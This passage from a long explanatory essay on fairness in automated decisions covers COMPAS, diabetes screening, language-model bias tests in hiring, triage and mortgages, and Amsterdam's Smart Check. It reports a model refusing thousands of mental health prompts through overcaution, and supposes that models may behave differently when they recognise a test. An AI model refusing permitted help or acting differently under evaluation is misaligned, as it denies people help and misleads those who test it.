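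One rule was to leave out race and ethnicity. A model that followed this rule, using only age and body mass index, underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. For example, it estimated a risk of 1.15% for slim 30-year-old Asian patients, whose actual risk was close to 2%. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening that was likely to benefit them, and about 9% of white patients would have had one that wasn't worthwhile.

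Another rule was to screen the same share of each group. With accurate risk estimates, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients were above the 1.5% threshold. Screening 85% of each group meant raising the threshold to about 2.5% for Asian patients and lowering it to about 1% for white patients. About 8% of Asian patients would lose a useful test, and 9% of white patients would gain a wasteful one.

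Equalising false negative rates had much the same effect. At the 1.5% threshold, screening missed 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. To miss 0.7% in both groups, doctors would have to use thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. This would close the gap partly by missing more Asian patients with diabetes.

This is a strong argument against imposing equality automatically, but several features of diabetes screening make it an unusually easy case. The person tested is also the one who benefits. The health survey includes laboratory results, so its records don't depend only on who could afford a doctor. Screening one patient doesn't prevent another from being screened. Pretrial detention has none of these features, because it harms the defendant for other people's benefit, relies on arrest records, and may fill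 a limited number of cells. Hospitals may also have good reasons to leave race out of medical predictions, such as avoiding the impression that it is a biological cause of disease, but a hospital that does so should know how many patients will miss a useful test.

### Matching the measure to the use

A deployer can start by asking whether the people a system flags will be punished or helped. Suppose judges add 12 months to the sentence of everyone COMPAS rates higher-risk. Under Chouldechova's analysis of such policies, the average extra sentence for people who wouldn't have reoffended is 12 months multiplied by the false positive rate. On ProPublica's figures, this is 5.4 months for Black defendants and 2.8 months for white ones. Calibration would not reveal this difference, so anyone using a score to punish people should examine false positive rates.

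If a high score instead leads to an offer of job training, the false negative rate matters more. COMPAS would have missed 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of Black ones, so white defendants would have the stronger complaint. Russell points out that the harm of unnecessary support depends on how welcome and how restrictive it is. A compulsory course that meets every weekday morning could make someone lose their job.

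According to Russell, most justice agencies don't compare the harms of false positives and false negatives. He mentions evaluations of youth risk assessments in Minnesota and New York that reported neither kind of error.

The choice of measure also depends on whether helping one person leaves less for another. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents with upcoming court dates. Missing court can lead to jail, so the city wants to pay for rides, but it has only $10,000. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, as they do in Boston, so their rides cost more. If the city tries to get as many people to court as possible, 730 more people attend, and about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. If it gives half of the rides to Black residents, 710 more people attend. Equal shares therefore mean that 20 more people miss court, which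 many residents might accept to give Black residents a larger share of the rides. In the diabetes example, equal shares have no such benefit because they make both groups worse off.

The accuracy of the outcome records may matter most, because calibration and error rates both depend on them. Suppose police catch three quarters of the people who reoffend in one neighbourhood and half in another. A defendant with a 30% chance of arrest then has a 40% chance of reoffending in the first neighbourhood and a 60% chance in the second. A score perfectly calibrated for arrests would therefore overstate the risk of reoffending in the first neighbourhood relative to the second. The American care algorithm had the same fault, but it used spending instead of arrests.

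Selection rates don't depend on outcome records, so they are useful when those records are suspect. A gap in selection rates doesn't prove discrimination, since it may reflect a real difference between the groups. American employers often use the "four-fifths rule", which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest rate for any group. Raghavan and Kim argue in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that this test is crude, missing some harmful practices and flagging some harmless ones.

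The table gives a reasonable starting measure for each of four uses. Anyone who finds a gap should investigate it before adjusting a threshold.

| Use | What to examine first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detaining defendants before trial | False positive rates, and how police produced the arrest records | A mistake costs someone their liberty, and arrests are a poor measure of crime |
| Screening for diabetes | Calibration in each group | Laboratory tests are fairly reliable, and there is enough screening for everyone who would benefit |
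| Choosing patients for a limited care programme | How sick the patients just above the cutoff are in each group | Places are scarce, and spending is a poor measure of need |
| Shortlisting applicants using managers' past ratings | Selection rates, and whether the ratings were fair | Prejudice in the ratings would affect calibration and error rates too |

### When people respond to the system

The impossibility results treat base rates as fixed, but people may behave differently if they know how a system will treat them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) shows that an institution can then achieve both error-rate parity and predictive parity. It first equalises the error rates, if necessary by adding randomness to its decisions. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties until both groups behave well at the same rate. With equal error rates and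 equal base rates, a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

Suppose a pollution inspector's software flags 70% of firms that break the rules and 10% of firms that follow them, in both the city and the countryside. Each flagged firm pays a £1,000 fine. Following the rules cuts a firm's expected fine from £700 to £100, so a firm complies if doing so costs less than £600. Compliance costs less than that for 80% of city firms but only 50% of rural ones, which are farther from a waste plant. A flag is therefore correct 64% of the time in the city and 88% of the time in the countryside. If 80% of rural firms could comply for less than £900, a rural fine of £1,500 would raise compliance there to 80%. Flags would then be correct 64% of the time in both places.

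Rural firms would now pay £500 more than city firms for the same offence, so the penalties would be unequal instead of the statistics. Penn and Patty acknowledge this and don't recommend any particular policy. They note that governments already base some fines on income, and they identify circumstances in which equal penalties are compatible with both statistical measures. Higher fines for a racial group would be much harder to defend than higher fines for rich people. The inspector could instead subsidise waste collection in the countryside, though Penn and Patty's model treats the costs of compliance as fixed. Changing fines or subsidies doesn't help when people can't choose the outcome, such as whether they have diabetes.

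### What do affected people prefer?

Mathematics can't determine how much accuracy to give up for equality, so some researchers have asked the public. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 Americans about automated decisions on medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. Some participants had to choose a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. For hiring, the options ranged from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that didn't favour brunettes but was highly inaccurate.

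People's preferences depended heavily on the decision involved. Many participants also considered a biased result inaccurate, so they didn't accept the distinction the question relied on. In three of the four scenarios, participants preferred a human to decide. Earlier studies that Bosri and colleagues review found that people disagree about which statistical measure is appropriate. They tend to put accuracy first in medicine and favour predictive parity when a decision involves sensitive characteristics.

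These surveys are weak guidance for choosing a measure. Hair colour has no history of exclusion comparable to that of race, and a system that "favours brunettes" could fail any of the measures. A participant who is told that flags are equally reliable across groups may approve, then change her mind when she learns that innocent people in one group are four times as likely to be flagged. Before asking people which measure they prefer, a deployer should show them how reliable the flags are for each group, how often innocent people in each group are flagged, and what would happen to the people flagged.

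## Are language models biased when they help to make these decisions?

Most of the measures in the COMPAS dispute relied on records of what real people later did. A company that starts using a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude to read job applications usually has no such records. It didn't train the model either, so unlike the manufacturer of the American care algorithm, it can't add missing examples or choose a better target. It can only choose a model, write the instructions (the *prompt*), and decide what the model reads and who acts on the answer.

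The model's developer controls the training but can't know the stakes, because one customer may use the model to suggest films and another to screen tenants. Language models also read free text, which can reveal more about a person than a form with fixed fields. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research, covering nine models, in which the wording of anonymised résumés still revealed the applicants' demographic groups.

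### Changing only the name

Without outcome records, researchers look for bias with a *paired test*. They give the model two copies of an application that differ only in a name, pronoun or dialect. Economists had long tested human employers the same way, by sending them fictitious résumés.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 pairs of résumés, each pair having one résumé with a typically White name and one with a typically Black name. It gives both candidates the same answer in 900 pairs. In 70 pairs it invites only the White-named candidate, and in 30 only the Black-named one. The gap in invitation rates is (70 − 30)/1,000, or 4 percentage points. If the names made no difference, each of the 100 split pairs would be equally likely to favor either candidate, and a split as uneven as 70 to 30 would almost never happen by chance.

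A paired test can find one kind of bias, but passing it doesn't rule out others. It shows whether a cue changes the answer, not whether either answer is right, so a model that rejected everyone would pass. The DWP model that flagged Ana would also pass, even though it flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. Nationality isn't one of its inputs, so changing hers would leave her score the same.

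### The first tests

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model made by the researchers' own company, Anthropic. The researchers used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to grant a visa or approve an organ transplant. They combined these with nine ages, three genders and five racial groups to produce 9,450 versions.

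Claude 2.0 gave women, non-binary people and non-white people favourable answers more often than white men, and it gave people over 60 favourable answers less often. Race had a smaller effect when only a name indicated it. Adding a sentence to the prompt, such as one saying that discrimination is illegal, removed most of the bias. With the best instructions, belonging to a favoured group raised a 50% chance of a yes to about 54%. Tamkin and colleagues warned that a good result wouldn't be enough to justify using a model for such decisions, and Anthropic did not permit that use.

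Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, found bias in the opposite direction by changing only how people wrote. Without mentioning race, they compared tweets in African American English with tweets in standard American English, including 2,019 direct translations. One tweet might begin "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy".

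The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose conviction for 68.7% of the African American English texts and 62.1% of the standard English ones. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the African American English texts and 22.8% of the standard English ones. Courts don't decide cases from a tweet alone, so these figures show an association in the models but don't measure how much harm the models would do in a courtroom.

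GPT-4 associated African Americans with words such as "brilliant" when the prompt named them, but it associated their dialect with words such as "suspicious". Training on human feedback improved the associations with the named group but did not clearly change those with the dialect. A developer who tested only prompts that named the group could easily have concluded that the training had worked.

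### Hiring: the gap changes direction

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of 6,006 real American job advertisements. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, invited only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap was 2.1 percentage points, slightly larger than the 1.6 points that economists had found among large American employers.

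None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex. The claim that bias reversed after 2023 depends on a single older model, but the results for the 13 later models are good evidence that newer models don't simply reproduce employers' old preferences in this test.

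A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). The 3-point gap implies that it invited only the Black-named candidate in about 2,180 of these and only the White-named one in about 1,460. Many candidates of both races therefore lost an interview because of their name, though some of this probably reflects quirks of particular names rather than race.

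*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether the prompts that reduced bias for Tamkin and colleagues would also work in a more realistic setting. In a simple test, instructions against bias nearly eliminated the gap between demographic groups. The gap returned when the researchers kept those instructions but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. It reached 12 points in some cases and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. One model's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

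The culture description from Meta's careers page mentioned diversity, which might have explained the gap, but the gap remained after Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases. With Meta's description, the gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test its system, find no bias, and then unknowingly introduce one by changing a sentence about how selective to be.

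Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed. Neither appeared in the model's written reasoning, so reading its explanations wouldn't have revealed the bias.

The researchers had more success altering the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and they found a direction in those numbers that separates, for example, Black-named from White-named candidates. Suppose the first group averages 4 along this direction and the second averages 2. The method sets every candidate to the midpoint, 3, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. The gap in the models' decisions fell below 2.5 points in every test, and scores on a general knowledge exam fell by at most 3.7 points. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, which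 a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

### Emergency medicine

Doctors at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. They repeated each case with 32 patient backgrounds, keeping the medical details the same, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income ones.

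*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. Neither clinical reasoning nor medical guidelines supported these differences.

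A newer model, GPT-5, did no better when Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested it on 500 emergency cases in *New Model, Old Risks?*. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended mental health screening in every case, while GPT-4o, an earlier model, did so in 41–73% of cases for comparable groups. GPT-5 also rated cases from several marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended fewer advanced tests for them.

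It is hard to call this a bias for or against these patients. A higher priority could save the life of someone whom doctors tend to neglect, but a gay man with a broken wrist gains nothing from a psychiatric assessment. Some differences could also be appropriate, since a homeless patient may need a different discharge plan, but screening everyone with a particular sexual orientation is much harder to defend.

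Other medical results are easier to interpret. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, and one, Qwen, recommended less pain medication for women. A woman in pain would clearly be worse off if a doctor followed that advice.

### Mortgages

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found this November that language models were biased against minorities in lending. The study took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and made a second version of each, moving the home to a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same.

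Three of the four small, open models denied the minority-neighbourhood version of an application significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of those with the neighbourhood changed. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood didn't reliably reduce the gap, and some anti-bias prompts widened it.

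The fourth model, Mistral-7B, denied both versions at nearly the same rate but usually gave more reasons for denying the minority-neighbourhood one. An applicant given a longer list of problems may think they have more to fix before reapplying. The differences were small, though. Even where the gap was widest for Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 2.46 and 2.27 reasons.

The study probably overstates the risk to a careful lender, because its prompts gave the percentage of minority residents. A lender has no good reason to supply that figure, but leaving it out might not solve the problem, since a model may have learned enough about a city to infer it from an address. The test also used only applications that human lenders had already denied, so it can't show which of the model's answers was right.

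### Why the results conflict

Llama-3.1-8B had the strongest preference for Black names of any model in the hiring test and the largest gap against minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage test. It makes little sense to ask whether the model is biased for or against minorities in general. The two tests involved different decisions and cues, and a neighbourhood doesn't reveal an individual applicant's race.

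In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts and found that different ways of indicating the same demographic group had only partly overlapping effects, and could change the size or even the direction of the bias. This may help explain why a test with Black names and one with Black dialect can lead to opposite conclusions, though Hofmann and colleagues also used older models, which may contribute to the difference.

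Some apparent biases may also be due to chance. Someone who makes 36 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level should expect about two false alarms even if no bias exists. The same paper describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who announced 36 comparisons in advance for hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only by name. None remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The choice between asking for ratings and asking for a ranking had effects about as large as the demographic ones. These results are a strong reason to doubt small gaps in a single test, but not the 20-point gap in the mortgage study, which appeared alongside many others in the same direction.

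### Should a fairness score count severe harms more?

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) proposes weighting each result by the seriousness of the use, so that a developer with dozens of such results can decide which matter most. It tests eight models on 12 datasets. The six datasets on medicine, law, recruitment or mental health have a weight of 3, the three on education, translation or film recommendations have a weight of 2, and the three on news summaries or chatbots have a weight of 1.

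A model receives a fairness score *s* between 0 and 1 on each dataset, where higher is better. If *w* is the dataset's weight, the overall score is

**HALF = 100 × (sum of *w* × *s*) / (sum of *w*).**

No model did well on every dataset. GPT-4.1 scored 0.68 in recruitment but 0.10 on one of the mental health datasets. When only a candidate's identity changed, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 9% of its recruitment decisions and the smallest Llama model changed 37%. Another Llama model refused to answer more than 6,200 mental health prompts, often when the person was a minor. Mekky and colleagues attribute these refusals to overcautious safety training, but a teenager in distress would still get less help than an adult.

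They also report that the weights substantially change the ranking, but their own figures don't support this. For all eight models, the "unweighted" score they print matches the result on one dataset, a chatbot test called BBQ, rather than the average of all 12. For the five highest-scoring models, the table compares the published weighted score with a true average of the 12 datasets and an average of only the six severe ones.

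| Model | Plain average | 3:2:1 weights | Severe uses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.9 | 60.7 | 59.5 |
| o4-mini | 55.5 | 58.5 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56.6 | 57.9 | 59.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52.7 | 52.1 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 43.3 |

Among these five models, the weights change the ranking only by swapping o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. They have little effect because half of the datasets already concern severe uses, so the weights raise those uses' share of the score only from a half to two thirds.

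The order of the weights is easy to defend. Mekky and colleagues base it on whether the harm can be reversed, how vulnerable the affected people are and how quickly the harm occurs. A biased assessment of suicide risk is worse than a biased news summary, but the paper doesn't show that it is three times as bad rather than 300. The size of the weights can change which model scores best. If the severe weight were 6 instead of 3, o4-mini would overtake Claude 4 Sonnet.

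Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are subjective and encourage users to choose their own. But a hospital should ignore the weights and look only at the medical results, because fair film recommendations can't compensate for biased medical advice. A weighted total is more useful to a developer, who has to decide which of many uses to improve first.

### Can a language model choose what to predict?

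Analysts also ask language models to write the code for ordinary risk scores. The language model may then choose what the score predicts, and the American care algorithm went wrong because it predicted the wrong thing. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether language models detect that past decisions affected the recorded outcomes.

Suppose a child welfare hotline wants to know which children are at risk without help. In one group of 100 children, 50% would be reported to the hotline again without help, but only 10% with help. Staff investigated and helped 90 of them, so the records show 9 new reports among those children and 5 among the other 10, for a total of 14. In another group of 100, 20% would be reported again without help, and staff helped none of them, so the records show 20 new reports. A model trained on these records would rank the second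 group as higher risk. If the hotline followed that ranking, staff would stop helping the children who needed help most.

One remedy is to train the model only on children whom staff didn't help. Five of the ten such children in the first group were reported again, which gives the correct risk of 50%. This works only if those ten were similar to the other 90 after accounting for the differences in their records.

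Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, a health care programme and a job training scheme. They varied the instructions and collected 9,240 responses. The newer models, available in September 2026, included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often the code used a suitable method.

| Models and instructions | Child welfare | Health care | Job training |
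|---|---|---|---|
| Older, no hint | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Newer, no hint | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Older, told how decisions affect outcomes | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Newer, told how decisions affect outcomes | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The newer models almost always solved the problem when someone pointed it out, but often didn't without that hint. They may have done better on the job training data because economists have written so much about it. In 57% of their child welfare responses without a hint, they noted the problem in the text but didn't fix it in the code. Most of those responses included an explicit warning that the code didn't predict what the risk would be without intervention, so a careful analyst might have caught the mistake.

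Many analysts may not be that careful. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of experts chose the outcome measure their AI assistant had been randomly instructed to favour. An analyst needs only a few sentences to describe how past decisions affected the records, but has to know that this matters.

This study tested whether the models chose a valid target, not whether their predictions were biased against a group. In the health care task, even a correct response predicted what patients' care would cost without the programme, so it could still underestimate the needs of Black patients, as the American care algorithm did.

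### From a test to a real decision

No language model in these experiments made a decision about a real person. Agarwal and colleagues used real mortgage applications, but the models' answers had no effect on the applicants. Mount Sinai planned to try models in hospitals after its test. The public evidence that language models respond differently to different groups is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how many people this has harmed.

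A benchmark can overestimate or underestimate that harm. A 12-point gap has no effect if recruiters ignore the model, but people often follow biased recommendations, and even a small gap could affect many applicants if thousands of employers use the same model. Karvonen and Marks show that a model that appears unbiased in one test can show bias after even a modest change to the prompt. Their own test was still simpler than real hiring because it usually left out a detailed job description.

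A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Two identical résumés with stereotypically Black and White names look like an experiment on discrimination. If the model responds by being especially careful, the test will underestimate bias in ordinary use. The model could also overcorrect and show a preference for Black candidates that might disappear in ordinary use. Karvonen and Marks's results are compatible with models being more careful in obvious tests, because bias appeared when the task became more realistic. But the added details could have changed the models' answers for other reasons, so the experiment doesn't establish that the models recognised the simpler test.

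An employer can reduce this uncertainty by testing the system it uses, with its own prompt and real applications. It could copy some applications, change the names, mix the copies in with the real ones, and delete them before a recruiter sees the results. The model would then have little information to distinguish the test from ordinary use, especially if it processes each application separately.

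Such a test needs many pairs to detect a small bias. Suppose changing the name changes 5% of decisions, and 60% of those changes favour one group, a gap of one percentage point overall. With 1,000 pairs, the split would be about 30 to 20, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 pairs, it would be about 300 to 200, which almost certainly isn't. A large employer could run this test in an afternoon, but a small one may need the model's developer or the software supplier to do it.

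## Does explicit fairness analysis prevent harm, and is fairness the right thing to analyse?

An employer who changes the names on real applications can find out whether a name affects the model's answers. Before relying on the model, the employer also needs to know whether it picks good candidates, whether the recruiters it would replace are any fairer, and what a rejected candidate can do about a mistake. A serious fairness analysis covers all of this, in roughly these steps:

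1. *State the use and whom it affects.* The deployer writes down what the system will help to decide, what happens to the people it flags, and which groups have most to lose.
2. *Measure present practice.* A model that wrongly flags 20% of honest applicants is an improvement on staff who wrongly flag 30%, but few organisations know the figure for their staff.
3. *Measure errors by group.* This includes checking some of the people the system didn't flag, because otherwise nobody will notice its false negatives.
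4. *Choose a fairness measure and defend it.* No useful system can satisfy every measure when base rates differ, so the deployer should explain what it is giving up.
5. *Test the system in live conditions.* The people who will use it may respond differently to different groups. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites an experiment in which judges read descriptions of defendants. Seeing a risk score lowered the chance of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4%, but raised it for poorer ones from 45.8% to 61.2%.
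6. *Let people appeal.* They need to know what information the decision relied on, and someone needs the time and authority to correct it.
7. *Decide in advance what would stop the project.* People who have spent years on a model can easily find reasons to keep a disappointing one.

Some governments have skipped even basic tests for bias. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam never ran code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam attempted most of the steps of a fairness analysis, so its experience is a good test of whether they work.

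### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, but they can delay money that the applicant badly needs. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The fullest account of what happened is a June 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which the Pulitzer Center also published.

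The team trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The team left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model that makes it fairly easy to see how much each characteristic adds to a score. Smart Check would flag anyone who scored above 0.56.

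These records had two weaknesses. Investigators had marked more than half of the cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the marking was partly subjective.

The city judged fairness by comparing the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that every group should bear an equal burden of needless investigations. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model.

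| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city's measure makes the problem look smaller than the false positive rate does. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants in these data were not worth investigating, compared with 40% of the non-Dutch applicants. Reducing the non-Dutch figure from 17.7% to 13.7% would have met the city's own standard, but non-Dutch applicants not worth investigating would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts.

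In May 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators checked the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured the caseworkers' mistakes, which more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

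The team then *reweighted* the training data, which means changing how much each past case counts. Suppose investigators found problems in 60 of 100 non-Western cases and in 40 of 100 Western ones. If each non-Western case with a problem counts as 0.83 of a case, and each one without a problem counts as 1.25, the cases with and without problems each add up to about 50. The opposite weights balance the Western cases in the same way. A model trained on the reweighted data is less likely to learn to treat signs of a non-Western background as signs of a problem.

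After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged nearly the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and other applicants had grown, and the team had not tried to correct the bias against men. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, warned that the model could still be unfair to particular combinations of groups, such as migrant women.

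In 2023 the city tried the model for about three months on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. That November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, cancelled the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

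Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low because the training data contained far more suspicious cases than the city normally receives. Raising the threshold would have fixed the excessive flagging.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the probability would be about one in thirty. A longer pilot could have reduced this uncertainty.

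### Did the analysis succeed?

Amsterdam can reasonably call this a success. It cancelled the model after three months, whereas the Dutch tax authority used its risk scores for years. If the projected savings had been real, they would have repaid the project's cost in less than three months, so the experiment was a sensible risk. The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before automating a decision.

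The critics also have a good case. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and advocates, had told the city to stop. The city had already taken some of the council's advice, such as removing age from the model, but continued with the project. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalls discussing whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. After the city cancelled the project, applicants returned to the caseworkers whose bias it had just measured. Amsterdam promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

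The public record of the project is also misleading. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as treating most groups more equally than existing practice and identifying suspicious applications better than staff do. The pilot contradicted the second claim and cast serious doubt on the first.

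On balance, the analysis prevented harm, because a worse model would otherwise have screened every applicant in the city. It didn't produce a fair model or make the caseworkers fairer. The live pilot was essential, because the reweighted model had looked fair and accurate in earlier tests, and a city that relied on those tests alone would have launched it.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center account, however, describes a human also reviewing each application. Randomly sending half of the applications to caseworkers would have made the comparison much clearer. The city had said it would judge the model on bias and performance, but Groot Wassink cancelled it when the team wanted about another year of testing. Agreeing on specific limits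 beforehand would probably have avoided that dispute.

### A fair tool that doesn't work

Amsterdam at least tested whether Smart Check worked. Many companies that sell hiring tools advertise that their products have passed a bias audit, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of validity, meaning whether the scores predict how well someone will do the job.

A hiring tool that chose applicants at random could easily pass a bias audit. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job and half of each group are suitable. Random selection might choose 200 men and 200 women, with half of each group suitable. Selection rates, false positive rates, false negative rates and the proportion of chosen applicants who are suitable would all be equal between the sexes, but the tool would be useless for identifying suitable applicants.

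Narayanan suspects that some real products aren't much better. Journalists who tested Retorio, which scores candidates on video, found that digitally adding a bookshelf or glasses to the same video greatly increased the score. Other products have candidates pop virtual balloons, and he thinks making people perform such tasks for a computer is demeaning. Employers mostly use these tools to hire shop and call centre workers, not the engineers and psychologists who design them. A measure that compares groups within one tool can't detect this, because everyone the tool assesses has to do the same tasks.

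Narayanan therefore considers it "effectively a category error" to ask whether an algorithm is fair. In his view, fairness is a property of the whole system that makes the decision, including its staff, its rules and the institution that runs it.

He also thinks that procedure and politics often matter more than statistical bias. People whom a program wrongly accuses of fraud need an explanation and an appeal, but organisations resist providing these because they require staff, and automation is often bought to reduce staffing. Even a well-measured disparity can leave a political question open. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery in neighbourhoods it said it had chosen for cost and efficiency, but Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in one. Statistics can't determine how much of America's history of segregation a delivery company should make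 up for.

This criticism is convincing against narrow bias audits, but much less so against the seven steps above, which require a deployer to compare the system with present practice, test it with its users and provide appeals. Narayanan accepts that unequal error rates can be a useful warning sign. His main disagreement with fairness researchers is about priorities. If a company has only enough time and money for one test, and its tool doesn't work, testing validity will do more good. He admits that it is unclear whether fairness work delays deeper reforms or just fails to bring them about.

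### Should the system exist at all?

The Participation Council argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that checking everyone with an algorithm was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It did not ask for a better model. At that rate of fraud, about 1,550 of the 1,600 people in the pilot had not committed fraud. In practice the model led to more investigations, which makes the council's objection much stronger. Otherwise, the city could have replied that caseworkers already read every application, so a model needn't intrude on more people.

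In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that this kind of question should come before any comparison of groups. If people object to face analysis because a government uses it for oppression, making it equally accurate for every race doesn't address their objection. They also warn that criticising a system for its bias can backfire, because a company may remove the disparity and keep doing what people objected to.

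The chapter compares automated decisions with a bureaucracy's decisions rather than an individual's. Bureaucracies have rules and appeals because individual officials can be biased or inconsistent, and automation may remove these protections. In one American program that assessed people for home care, an assessor recorded no foot problems for one person because that person was an amputee. A human reviewer could have noticed that this made no sense, but the software had no field for such a problem.

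In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) develop this objection into a general presumption against *predictive optimization*, which they define as predicting people's future outcomes with machine learning and using those predictions to make decisions about them. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight important ones, including COMPAS and the American care algorithm. They identified seven flaws that they think better engineering can't easily remove.

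| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting a higher bail because a defendant seems risky can make reoffending more likely |
| The recorded target differs from the real goal | Arrests stand in for crime |
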